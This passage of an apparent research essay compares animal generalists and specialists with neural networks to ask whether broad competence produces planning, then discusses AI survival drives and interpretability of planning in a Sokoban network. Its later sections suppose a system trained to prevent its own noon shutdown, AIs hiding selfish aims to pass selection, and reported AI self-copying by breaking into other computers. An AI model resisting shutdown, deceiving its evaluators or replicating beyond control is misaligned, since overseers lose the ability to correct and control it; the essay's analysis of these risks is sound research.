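The link between being a generalist and thinking flexibly seems moderately strong for two abilities: holding back a failing response among primates and inventing feeding techniques among birds. Generalists solve puzzle boxes better in some experiments, and specialists do in others. Generalists have no consistent advantage in learning which cue leads to food, and the specialist mouse lemur was clearly better at it. Changing habitats may make animals quicker to abandon an old feeding place, but the best evidence for that comes from only three species of bat.

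None of these abilities requires planning. In the cylinder task, an animal can succeed by repeating the detour it practiced with the opaque tube, so a firm habit may help. An animal can relearn where food is by trial and error, and a persistent animal can open a box by accident. Even a bird's new feeding technique might begin as a lucky peck that the bird later repeats.

Tests that make animals wait for a better reward come closer, because the animal has to give up food it can see for food it will get later. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* (2021) describes such a test with African grey parrots and three species of macaw. The greys, which are generalists, did best, but one of the macaws is also a generalist, so breadth of diet can't be the whole explanation. Waiting also requires only limited foresight, and an animal may learn from practice that waiting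 brings a better reward.

The string tests with mouse lemurs come closest to measuring whether an animal connects an action with its result, and they showed no difference between generalists and specialists. However, lemurs that repeated the first test scored very inconsistently, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

A better test would require a choice the animal had never practiced. Clarin and colleagues suggest one for their bats, some of which went straight ahead in the maze even though they had never found food that way. The test would be to open a new shortcut to the feeding box and see whether the bats use it. A bat that knew the layout could work out where the shortcut led, but one that only remembered its turns would have no reason to take it.

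## Can an animal be a generalist without planning, or plan while being a specialist?

Comparisons across species can show whether a broad diet and flexible thinking tend to go together, but exceptions are more useful for learning whether an animal can have one without the other. Some insects eat a huge range of plants and seem to plan nothing, while some spiders that specialize in hunting other spiders seem to plan their routes. Ant and honeybee colonies do many different kinds of work without any member directing it.

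### Insects that eat many plants

The caterpillar of the cotton bollworm moth eats at least 161 plant species from 49 families, including cotton, sweet corn and sunflower. The closely related oriental tobacco budworm eats mainly plants in the nightshade family, such as tobacco and hot pepper. If a broad diet required good judgment, the bollworm should choose its food at least as well as the budworm.

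The *neural limitations hypothesis* predicts that a generalist like the bollworm will take longer than a specialist to choose a plant, make more mistakes, or both. An insect's brain can process only so much information at once. A specialist only has to recognize the smell and taste of a few plants, but a generalist has to sort through the cues of many.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Higher plasticity in feeding preference of a generalist than a specialist*, raised caterpillars of both species on a single food from hatching. They then offered each caterpillar disks cut from the leaves of two or three plants, and measured the area it ate. When the choice was between tobacco and cotton, tobacco made up the following average shares of the meal:

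| Food during growth | Bollworm (generalist) | Budworm (specialist) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial diet | 66% | 99% |
| Tobacco | 86% | 99% |
| Cotton | 24% | Not tested |

The bollworms came to prefer whichever plant they had grown up on, while the budworms ate almost nothing but tobacco. The budworms' upbringing still had some effect. Given tobacco and pepper, those raised on pepper took 78% of their meal from tobacco, compared with about 95% or more for the other budworms.

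Wang and colleagues count their results as support for the neural limitations hypothesis, partly because a third plant weakened the bollworms' preferences. Bollworms raised on cotton took 76% of their meal from cotton when the alternative was tobacco. When pepper was added, they hardly ate it, but cotton's share fell to 37% and they no longer clearly preferred cotton to tobacco. An option that an animal ignores should not change how it ranks the other two, so the bollworms do seem to have had trouble choosing. But the experimenters measured the area eaten, not the time taken or how well the bollworms grew afterward. A bollworm that keeps eating the plant it was raised on may be choosing sensibly.

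Beetles provide evidence against the hypothesis. In *Parent–offspring conflicts, "optimal bad motherhood" and the "mother knows best" principles*, García-Robledo and Horvitz (2012) studied four species of rolled-leaf beetle in a Costa Rican rainforest where plants from other regions had recently arrived. Two were generalists that ate 15 and 10 kinds of plant, and two were specialists that ate four and two. Where a female lays her eggs matters because the larvae rarely leave that plant.

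The experimenters gave each mated pair leaves from a native plant and an introduced one, and counted the eggs on each after 72 hours. They also raised larvae on each plant to see how many survived. In three of the four comparisons for generalists, the females' choices matched the larvae's survival: they laid more eggs on the plant where larvae survived better, or divided them evenly if survival was the same. The specialists' choices matched in only one of three. Females of one specialist species laid about as many eggs on an Asian ginger as on their native plant, even though about 97% of larvae raised on the ginger died. Seven comparisons are too few to show that generalists choose better, but a broad diet did not appear to be a handicap in them.

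Generalists might cope with so many cues by learning which ones matter locally. In *Experience-dependent mushroom body plasticity in butterflies* (van Dijk, Janz and colleagues, 2017), female butterflies of three species spent four days either with a single nettle or with eight plants that the experimenters kept rearranging. One species lays eggs on plants from four orders, and the other two lay only on nettles. The growth of a brain region involved in learning depended much more on how complex the surroundings were in the generalist than in the specialists. The experiment didn't test what the butterflies had learned, and the two specialists belong to the same genus, so ancestry could explain the difference. If generalists do cope by learning local cues, a broad diet favors learning in these insects, but this learning is still a way of forming habits.

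### Digestion in place of judgment

An animal that can safely eat almost anything has little need to choose well. Among the rolled-leaf beetles, adults of the species with the broadest diet lived as long on a banana plant from India as on their native plant, and longer on a plant introduced from the Caribbean and northern South America. García-Robledo and Horvitz conclude that the beetles were already partly adapted to plants that had evolved apart from them for 40 to 60 million years. The adults' bodies could already handle the new leaves, so they didn't have to work out whether the leaves were safe.

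A simple calculation shows how tolerance reduces the value of judgment. Suppose an insect meets two plants equally often, and its chances of survival are S<sub>1</sub> on one and S<sub>2</sub> on the other. Eating whichever plant comes first gives an average of (S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub>)/2, and always choosing the better plant gives the larger of the two. Perfect judgment is therefore worth

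|S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>2</sub>| / 2.

If the chances are 50% and 6%, judgment adds 22 percentage points. If a tougher gut raises the 6% to 46%, judgment adds only 2 points, which may not be worth the time and energy it takes.

However, the beetles' larvae usually survived less well on the new plants than on native ones. The new plants also all belonged to families that the beetles already ate, so tolerance helped only with plants similar to their existing food.

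Eating 161 plants also probably doesn't amount to 161 kinds of task, since a caterpillar bites, swallows and breaks down poisons in much the same way on each plant. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, tasks count separately only if they have nothing in common, so the bollworm might face very few. These insects are good evidence that a broad diet doesn't require planning, but weaker evidence about whether competence at more varied tasks does.

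### A spider that hunts spiders

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders. They often invade a web and pluck the silk, sometimes imitating a trapped insect to lure the owner closer. The owner may eat the *Portia* instead. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020), jumping spiders' brains would fit on a pinhead, and even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons. In the wild, *Portia* sometimes take a long detour to reach a web, losing sight of the prey on the way.

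Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested whether *Portia* and related spiders choose such routes in advance:

1. A spider comes out on top of a tower. It can see two boxes, one with lures made from dead spiders and one with pieces of leaf, and a winding walkway to each.
2. The boxes are too far away to reach by leaping. The tower's platform stands in water, which these spiders avoid, so the only dry way to the prey is along the correct walkway.
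3. The spider looks around and climbs down. It can no longer see the prey, and the experimenters remove the contents of both boxes.
4. The spider has to walk away from where the prey was to reach the start of the correct walkway. Sometimes it has to pass the wrong walkway first.
5. The experimenters record which walkway it takes. Each spider gets only one trial and has never seen the equipment before.

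All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross, Carvell and colleagues report 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones, a 94% success rate compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because each spider had only one trial, it could not have learned the answer by trial and error. Heading straight for the prey or taking the first walkway would have failed too often to explain this success rate.

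In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson gave spiders one walkway and sometimes added a direct path. With the direct path, 49 of 60 spiders headed for it and 11 chose the walkway. Without it, 38 of 60 chose the walkway and 22 went to the edge of the water where the direct path would have started. When the box held leaves instead of prey, none of the 49 spiders took the walkway. So the spiders' choices depended on what was in the box and which routes were open.

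These results are less impressive than the 94%. More than a third of the spiders went the wrong way when only the detour would work. Of the 38 that chose the walkway, only 12 reached the end within 45 minutes without doubling back. This fits poorly with Cross and Jackson's suggestion that choosing the route is the main decision and that a spider then just follows the path.

### A plan, or a remembered place?

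A spider could pass the tower test without planning. While on the tower, it could follow the walkway back from the prey with its eyes and remember where the walkway began. After climbing down, it would only have to go there. The test certainly requires working memory, which is information that an animal keeps ready for use over a short time. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (Earl, 2023) uses the test of 15 species as evidence of working memory.

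Other experiments show what *Portia* can remember. In one described by Cross, Carvell and colleagues, a spider prepared to attack a lure, and a shutter then hid it for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose, fewer spiders attacked if the lure was now a different prey species or color, but turning the same lure to face another way made no detectable difference. The spiders evidently kept some information about what they would find, which is a small piece of a world model, but this kind of memory doesn't require comparing different actions.

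Cross and Jackson reject the idea that *Portia* makes up for a small brain by following simple rules. They also reject "extended cognition", in which an animal uses its surroundings for some of the processing its brain would otherwise do. Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, write more cautiously that spiders "behave as if planning routes in advance". The tower test weakens the extended-cognition explanation, because the experimenters take the prey away before the spider chooses. But the walkways stay in place, so the spider only has to remember which one to use.

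Even so, the simpler explanation comes close to planning. Some route-finding programs also work backward from the goal until they reach a place where the traveler can start. The spider has compared the consequences of two actions if it checks both walkways and picks the one that leads to prey, but not if it looks only for whatever is connected to the prey. Both explanations predict the same choices in this test. The most reasonable reading is probably that *Portia* can make a plan with one decision when it can see the whole problem from the start.

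Not every jumping spider can do this. In *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders*, Aguilar-Arguello, Gerhard and Nelson gave two species from another branch of the family a choice of four routes, two short and two long. One route of each length led to a dead fly. One species preferred short routes but didn't prefer the ones that led to prey, and the other seemed to choose at random. Four routes are harder to compare than two, so the experiments don't show exactly how far the species differ. Still, the results fit the idea that hunting dangerous spiders favored the ability to choose routes in advance. The evidence for it is limited, because the 15 successful species all belong to one subfamily and may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor.

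*Portia* is therefore a fairly good example of planning without a broad diet. But its way of life isn't simple, because it hunts many kinds of spider and its best next move depends on how the other animal responds, as in Mugan and MacIver's simulated chases.

### Colonies without a planner

A honeybee colony feeds larvae, builds comb, guards the entrance, gathers food and keeps its nest at a steady temperature. These tasks differ from one another much more than eating cotton differs from eating tobacco. The colony divides its work among simple responders, as the clinic does with its AI services, but it has no orchestrator, since the queen lays eggs and gives no orders.

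One mechanism that can make this work is the *response threshold*. Each task has a stimulus that grows as the task goes undone, such as the heat of the nest, and workers differ in how strong the stimulus must be before they act. In a model that Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg published in 1996, a worker starts the task with probability

p = s² / (s² + θ²),

where s is the strength of the stimulus and θ is the worker's threshold. When the two are equal, the probability is one half.

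| Strength of stimulus | Worker with θ = 1 | Worker with θ = 2 | Worker with θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 50% |

As the nest warms, the bees with low thresholds start to fan their wings. The others carry on with other work unless the nest keeps warming, in which case more of them join in. The same thing happens if a predator eats the first fanners, so the colony replaces missing workers without any bee keeping count.

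Edward O. Wilson found this kind of flexibility in ants in 1984. Some ant species have small workers that do most of the chores and large-headed workers that do few. When Wilson removed most of the small workers, the large ones took over many of their chores within about an hour.

Differences between workers keep the response steady. If every bee had the same threshold, they would start fanning together, cool the nest too much and then stop together. Julia Jones and colleagues reported in 2004 that genetically diverse honeybee colonies kept their nests at a more stable temperature than uniform ones.

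Colonies fail when a stimulus stops being a good guide to what they need. Army ants follow one another's scent trails, and a group cut off from the rest can follow its own trail in a circle until many of the ants die. Every ant is obeying a rule that normally keeps it with the colony. Slow-acting poison bait exploits a similar weakness, since workers treat it as food, carry it home and feed it to the others.

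A scent trail can also keep a colony on a poor route. In 1989, Simon Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a long path to food and added a shorter one later. Most of the ants kept using the long path because it already had a strong scent. An ant that could compare the two routes would have switched, but no ant could, and the colony had no other way to compare them.

Colonies can sometimes compare alternatives. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect different cavities and dance longer for the better ones, which sends more scouts to those sites. The swarm usually settles on a good site even if no scout has visited every cavity. But the scouts judge cavities they have visited, and the swarm doesn't need to predict what would happen in each.

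A colony is therefore stronger evidence than a caterpillar that a system can do many kinds of tasks without planning. But the colony's ancestors faced these tasks repeatedly, which gave selection time to adjust the thresholds. Many of its failures happen when the old stimuli are misleading, which is when judgment is needed.

### Special-purpose modules or general intelligence?

A single brain might also divide its work among specialized parts. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that the human mind resembles "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". They think each of these modules evolved to solve a particular problem our ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate or avoiding a predator. If they are right, even human competence, the broadest known, might come largely from a collection of narrow abilities.

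*Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* (Egeland, 2022) describes two arguments for this view. One is that animals face only particular problems, never a "general problem", so a general problem solver would have nothing to solve. The other is that a general mechanism would have to consider every conceivable action. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences, and an animal that examined them all would never act.

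Neither argument is conclusive. Egeland replies that one general mechanism could solve many particular problems if specialized systems, such as vision, supplied it with information. It could also coordinate specialized systems instead of examining every possibility itself. Wentworth's account of search gives another answer to the second argument, which is that a search can be far shorter if it ignores most of the constraints at first.

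In 2017 Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence for the opposing view, that animals have *general intelligence*, meaning an ability to gain knowledge, use it in familiar and new situations, and solve new problems. The main evidence is that animals that do well on one test often do well on others. Cross, Carvell and colleagues describe an experiment in which 56 mice took five learning tests. Mice that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 38% of the variation in scores. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) report in *A Modular Mind?* that in another analysis, of 24 genera of primates, a single factor explained about 85% of the variation.

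Amici and colleagues suspect that such figures can be too high. Tests that seem different may demand the same skill, and many mouse tests involve navigation. Combining published results may also make differences in method look like differences between species. To reduce these problems, they used data on 99 individual apes and monkeys, from seven species, that had taken similar tests. The 17 tasks covered four areas: resisting a tempting response, remembering where food was, following food as it moved, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food closer.

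The species' overall level of performance explained 17% of the variation in scores, and abilities specific to one area explained another 17%, which supports a mixture of general and specialized ability. Amici and colleagues also point out that if one species does better on one task and another species does better on a second, at least some ability must be specialized. The two mouse lemurs fit that pattern, since each did better on different tests.

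Specialized skills may also matter more for survival than general ability does. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert and recorded which ones lived through the dry season. Mice that were better at solving problems or at holding back a failing response were more likely to survive, but a combined intelligence score did not predict survival. The study covers one population under one set of hardships, and a more general ability might matter more in another environment.

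Scores that rise together don't prove that a brain contains one general mechanism. Faster nerve signals might improve many separate modules at once, as a faster computer speeds up all the programs it runs. Several modules could also have evolved together because the same way of life required them all. Even strong evidence for a general factor would not be evidence of planning, because the factor might reflect better learning or attention.

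*Portia* and its relatives show how a specialized skill can become more general. These spiders often work out which signals to pluck on a web by trial and error, repeating those that get the right response and changing those that don't. Cross, Carvell and colleagues describe experiments that put spiders on a small island in a tray of water, a problem they would rarely meet in nature. A spider could leave by swimming, or by leaping and then swimming. The experimenters picked one method at random to succeed. They used a plastic scoop to make waves that pushed the spider forward if it chose that method and back if it chose the other.

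Seven species that work out web signals by trial and error tended to repeat a method that had succeeded and switch after one that had failed. Two related species that aren't known to use such signals showed no evidence of doing this. Similarly, within one species of *Portia* in the Philippines, spiders from a rainforest with many kinds of prey spider used trial and error more, both on webs and on the island, than spiders from a pine forest with fewer kinds. Greater variety within a specialized diet thus went together with a more general ability to learn from failure, though the island test required no planning.

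## How far can evolution tell us what AI training will produce?

The animal evidence suggests that planning helps when the right move depends on events as they unfold, and that an animal with a varied diet often needs only more habits. Neural networks may not follow the same pattern, because training makes some abilities easier to acquire than natural selection does and makes others unnecessary.

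### A biological rule in neural networks

Stephens's theory holds that learning helps an animal when conditions change between generations and experience is a reliable guide. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, looked for the same pattern in transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer can answer from its weights, which change only during training, or it can work out what to do from examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Ku and colleagues compare answers stored in the weights to inborn traits, and in-context learning to flexibility within a lifetime.

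In one of their tasks, a network saw two images of handwritten characters, each labeled 0 or 1, and had to label a third image. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third, so the network could copy that image's label. The network could also memorize the labels of all 1,623 characters. The experimenters varied how often the correct labels changed during training and how often the labels on the first two images were right. In another task, networks predicted a point on a wave from ten examples, which were sometimes noisy. The experiments took 819 training runs.

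To find out which strategy a network had learned, the experimenters gave it examples that contradicted its training. They then calculated

S = E<sub>w</sub> / (E<sub>c</sub> + E<sub>w</sub>),

where E<sub>w</sub> is the distance between the network's answer and the one its training called for, and E<sub>c</sub> is the distance from the answer that the prompt implied. A score near 1 means that the network followed the prompt, and a score near 0 means that it relied on its weights.

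As the theory predicts, networks mostly relied on their weights when the task stayed the same, and followed the prompt when the task kept changing and the examples were reliable. The exception was that if the labels in the prompt were always right, networks kept copying them even when the correct labels never changed. Animals, by contrast, tend to lose flexibility they don't need, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that networks may differ because keeping in-context learning takes almost no resources, or because 1,623 labels are too hard to memorize. In a related test with only 100 characters, networks memorized the labels first and switched to the prompt later, so the difficulty of learning each strategy does affect which appears first.

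This is good evidence that a biological rule about flexibility can apply to networks, although the networks were small and the tasks artificial. We can learn little about planning from it, because a network can copy a label without predicting any consequences.

### Memory, energy and learning after training

A genome is much too small to list every connection in a large brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the human genome holds about 10<sup>9</sup> bits, and that a list of every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10<sup>15</sup>. Genes therefore supply rules for wiring the brain. These rules can produce elaborate inborn behavior, such as a spider's web-building, but the size of the genome still limits how many unrelated responses an animal can be born with.

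A large network can store far more. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits for each parameter, or weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this figure with another estimate, of about 2 bits, to give a range of 2 to 4. The K3 model that Kimi (2026) announced has 2.8 trillion parameters. If the figure of 3.6 bits holds for a model that large, K3 can store

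2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 3.6 ≈ 10<sup>13</sup> bits,

or about 10,000 times as much as the human genome.

So a network might become broad by storing answers where an animal would have to learn or plan. How much this weakens the inference from animals to AI depends on the kind of breadth. With 10,000 times the memory, a system can store answers for 10,000 times as many unrelated tasks. Within a single task, though, a plain table of answers doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no fact the answer depends on, so 13 more facts would use up nearly all the extra memory. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorize until their capacity is full and then begin to generalize, so a large memory may only delay the need for general methods.

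A small memory also doesn't guarantee general skills. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, and compressed its weights 322-fold by having a much smaller network generate them. The compressed version got 94% of digits right with no further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. But when they retrained it to recognize clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network starting from scratch. Compression did help in a harder test, where they took a network trained on photographs and reused its early layers to read house numbers.

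Brains also use a lot of energy, and Mery and Kawecki's flies had lower fitness just from having the ability to learn. A transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic per word whether its weights hold memorized answers or a way of using the prompt, so training may preserve flexible abilities that evolution would remove. Long plans still cost money, because the system has to produce and compare more steps. But a company can spend heavily on one valuable answer, while an animal's energy is limited by the food it finds. As far as energy is concerned, the animal evidence probably understates how much planning to expect from AI.

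Animals also keep learning all their lives, whereas developers usually train a model and then leave its weights fixed. An animal in a new place can often get by on trial and error, but a model with fixed weights can't form lasting habits, so it has to rely on stored answers, the information in its context, or planning. This makes planning more useful to the model, but training will favor planning only if it includes unfamiliar situations.

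This difference may be shrinking. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, major laboratories are investing in agents that refine their own prompts, memory and even parameters as they work, although most such systems soon stop improving. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model for robots that can respond to surprises while it plans, such as an object weighing less than expected. Such systems could replace some planning with trial and error. Developers can also transfer what one copy of a system learns to all the others, whereas a fly's offspring don't inherit what it has learned about pineapple. This makes stored habits more valuable in AI, because each has to be learned only once.

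### Learning from human planners

Language models learn from a library of other agents' plans, which no animal does. People wrote most of the text these models learn to predict, and it is full of strategies, ambitions and fear of death. Eric Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel" in *The Resource Frame*, an essay from November 2025 that he revised and retitled in January 2026.

Learning to predict what people write makes planning more likely in language models, regardless of how broad their training is. A model trained only on the letters of military commanders might learn to plan because planning helped it predict what the commanders would write. So planning in a broad language model is weak evidence that breadth produced it.

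Text could also teach a model to act as if it had standing goals. Drexler thinks that such patterns depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's drives. The philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a model will write like a rogue AI in a story about one, just as it will profess undying love in a romance. This explanation is plausible for a single reply, but a model that can send messages and move money could do damage while playing a part. And if enough different contexts set off the same behavior, that behavior would be hard to distinguish from a standing goal. Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

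### Would training produce a drive to survive?

An animal's most persistent aims include staying alive and reproducing. Drexler argues that these come from the way evolution selects:

1. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. One that fails to keep itself alive long enough to reproduce leaves no descendants.
2. Every ability an animal has therefore evolved in the service of survival and reproduction.
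3. AI development selects weights, network designs and training methods according to how well they perform tasks. The system's own survival is not part of the score.
4. Broad ability can therefore develop without a basic drive to survive. By default, a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role.

Drexler adds that AI systems can do without much of what organisms need. A system can preserve its knowledge without preserving any individual copy, for example when many copies share what they learn and developers delete the old ones. In his view, AI can still learn to pursue goals or protect itself from human text, reinforcement learning or deliberate design, but developers can change each of those.

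This is a strong argument against assuming that AI will inherit animal drives, but survival can matter even when it isn't part of the score. Suppose developers train a clinic system in simulation and reward it for the number of patients seen by evening. If simulated staff sometimes switch it off at noon and it can prevent this, training will favor preventing it. The system would have learned to keep itself running until a task is done, which is less than wanting to survive in general. Developers could avoid this by scoring the system only up to the moment of shutdown and making sure that an early shutdown doesn't lower the score.

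Drexler's argument also doesn't rule out standing goals unrelated to survival. For example, a company could reward a system for reducing missed appointments month after month. The argument is modest but useful evidence about the requirement version, because it explains why all known broad intelligences could have survival drives even if broad intelligence doesn't require them.

### Selection among products

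Even if training doesn't reward survival, the market might. For instance, if staff can easily remove one AI booking system but have come to depend on another, the second may last longer whether or not it works better. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development meets biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals, and thinks those agents will tend to deceive people and seek power.

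In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, reply that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Selfishness is common in wild animals because nobody chooses which of them reproduce. Breeders of many kinds of dog have favored obedient animals and killed or refused to breed aggressive ones. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, copy and discard, so Boudry and Friederich think "domestication" is the better comparison.

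They also note that companies borrow ideas from one another and redesign products from scratch, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes within separate family lines. Competition can favor safety too. For example, airlines became safer while competing for passengers because passengers and regulators cared about crashes.

The domestication argument shows that competition does not lead directly to selfishness, but it makes the outcome depend on what the people doing the selecting want. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill. Breeders can also want persistence. A good sheepdog keeps working until the flock is in, and a business may prefer a system that keeps looking for savings without being asked. So domestication gives little reason to expect a drive to survive, but it could easily produce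 standing goals. If it did, that would support the version of the claim about what people choose to build.

Broad competence makes it harder for people to select for the traits they want in an AI system. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a general system can fail in many more ways than a nuclear reactor, so regulators can't easily list the dangers in advance. They reply that more uses also bring more tests and requirements, none of which favors selfishness. They seem right about which traits are favored, but the tests won't necessarily select for those traits accurately.

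Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses would find no such failure about 90% of the time (0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.905), but a million uses would produce about 100 failures. In response, Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged by outward traits, without understanding genetics. But dogs can't study the tests or imitate the traits their breeders want. Boudry and Friederich agree that an AI could hide selfish aims to pass selection, but reply that this scenario assumes the AI is already selfish, so the scenario can't explain where the selfishness came from.

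Boudry also reports an objection from Müller and colleagues that people select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species. He responds that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability alone doesn't create a drive to escape, but chess programs are too narrow to find a way around an off switch, since they process only chess positions and moves.

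Both sides agree that the comparison with domestication would fail if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control and compete for computers and money. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They say this ability did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Selection would then favor survival directly, and Drexler's third premise would no longer hold.

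### Testing the part that may carry over

Biological evidence is a better guide to when AI will plan than to what goals it will have. Whether planning helps depends largely on the task, and a predator that reacts to its prey poses the same problem for an animal and a neural network. A drive to survive depends instead on what selection rewards, and ordinary AI training doesn't reward the same things as natural selection.

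To confirm even the part about planning, researchers would need to vary the structure of the task separately from the number of tasks. They could train networks on chases like those in Mugan and MacIver's simulation, using the same model-free method and amount of practice throughout, and no human text. If the biological pattern carries over, the results should look roughly like this:

| Training | Predator follows a fixed path on each grid | Predator reacts to the prey |
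|---|---|---|
| One grid | One stored route | Stored reactions in a large network, perhaps planning in a small one |
| Many grids | Many stored routes, while memory lasts | Planning |

Instead of planning, a network with enough memory could store a move for each of the roughly 50,000 combinations of prey and predator positions on one grid. At 2 bits per move and 3.6 bits per parameter, that would take about 28,000 parameters. A thousand unrelated grids would take about 28 million. Varying the size of the network would therefore show whether planning appears when the network is too small to store every move.

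Researchers would also need a test that separates planning from habit. Like Ku and colleagues, they could create a situation where the two lead to different moves. For example, they could close a gap in the obstacles that the prey had always used and show the network the new layout. A planner should choose another route before it reaches the gap. A flexible habit might sometimes do the same, so they would also have to check whether the network predicts future positions internally and uses those predictions to choose its move.

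If planning appeared equally often in all four conditions, or depended only on the training method, the biological pattern would be a poor guide to AI. If planning appeared mainly with reactive predators, and more often as the number of grids grew, the pattern would have carried over to AI, and breadth would matter most where events are hard to anticipate.

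## Do neural networks learn to plan when nobody builds planning in?

Researchers have looked inside several networks for predictions that guide the next move. The evidence is clearest for a small network that plays a puzzle game and more mixed for language models.

### What counts as evidence of a plan

Researchers usually look for planning with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity to predict something else, such as a move the network will make ten steps later. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that move, but the network may not use that information to choose its moves. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, even though the task requires no planning.

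Researchers therefore also change the network's internal activity to see how its behavior changes. Suppose the activity seems to encode a plan to go left around a wall. If the network uses that plan, replacing "left" with "right" in the activity should make the network go right and also change its moves on the way to the wall. If nothing changes, the network wasn't using the information.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Hanna and Ameisen set two requirements for language models. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). After "The capital of Texas", for example,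 a model may already represent "Austin", but it would probably write "is" next anyway, so this would not be backward planning.

The standard for language models is easier to meet in one respect. Planning in the full sense requires comparing options, but a model could meet this standard by settling on a word and preparing for it without comparing it with any other.

### A network that plays Sokoban

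In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid with walls until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps of play, with no built-in search procedure. However, its design, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, suits the game well. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network runs through these layers three times before every move.

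Networks of this design had already outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, and they solved more puzzles when given extra time before moving. This suggests planning, but a complicated set of learned heuristics might produce the same behavior.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would keep track of two things for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. For each value k, a probe learns a list of 32 weights, w<sub>k</sub>, and computes the score

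w<sub>k</sub> · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square. The value with the highest score is the probe's prediction. These probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board, so the network had worked out much of the information itself. Including the numbers for neighboring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for each square at that square.

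When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the first path was blocked and the network replaced it with a longer one. In others, it switched a box to a different target. The researchers also made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. With each pass, the arrows tended to better match what the player went on to do.

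The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. Left alone, the network chose the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one:

g′ = g + w<sub>k</sub>.

As a control, they did the same with random weights of similar size. The network solved the puzzle by the long route in the following shares of cases:

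| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random weights sometimes worked, so part of the effect may come from just disrupting the short route. But the differences are large, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also changed to match the new route.

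The plans also seem to have grown forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several paths growing at once. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work. With four options at each step, a ten-step search from one end covers about 4<sup>10</sup>, or a million, sequences. Two five-step searches, one from each end, together cover 2 × 4<sup>5</sup>, or about 2,000.

### How the network compares routes

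This evidence is weakest on whether the network evaluates its plans, because there it rests on examples of plans that changed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) filled much of that gap by tracing the connections inside another network of the same design.

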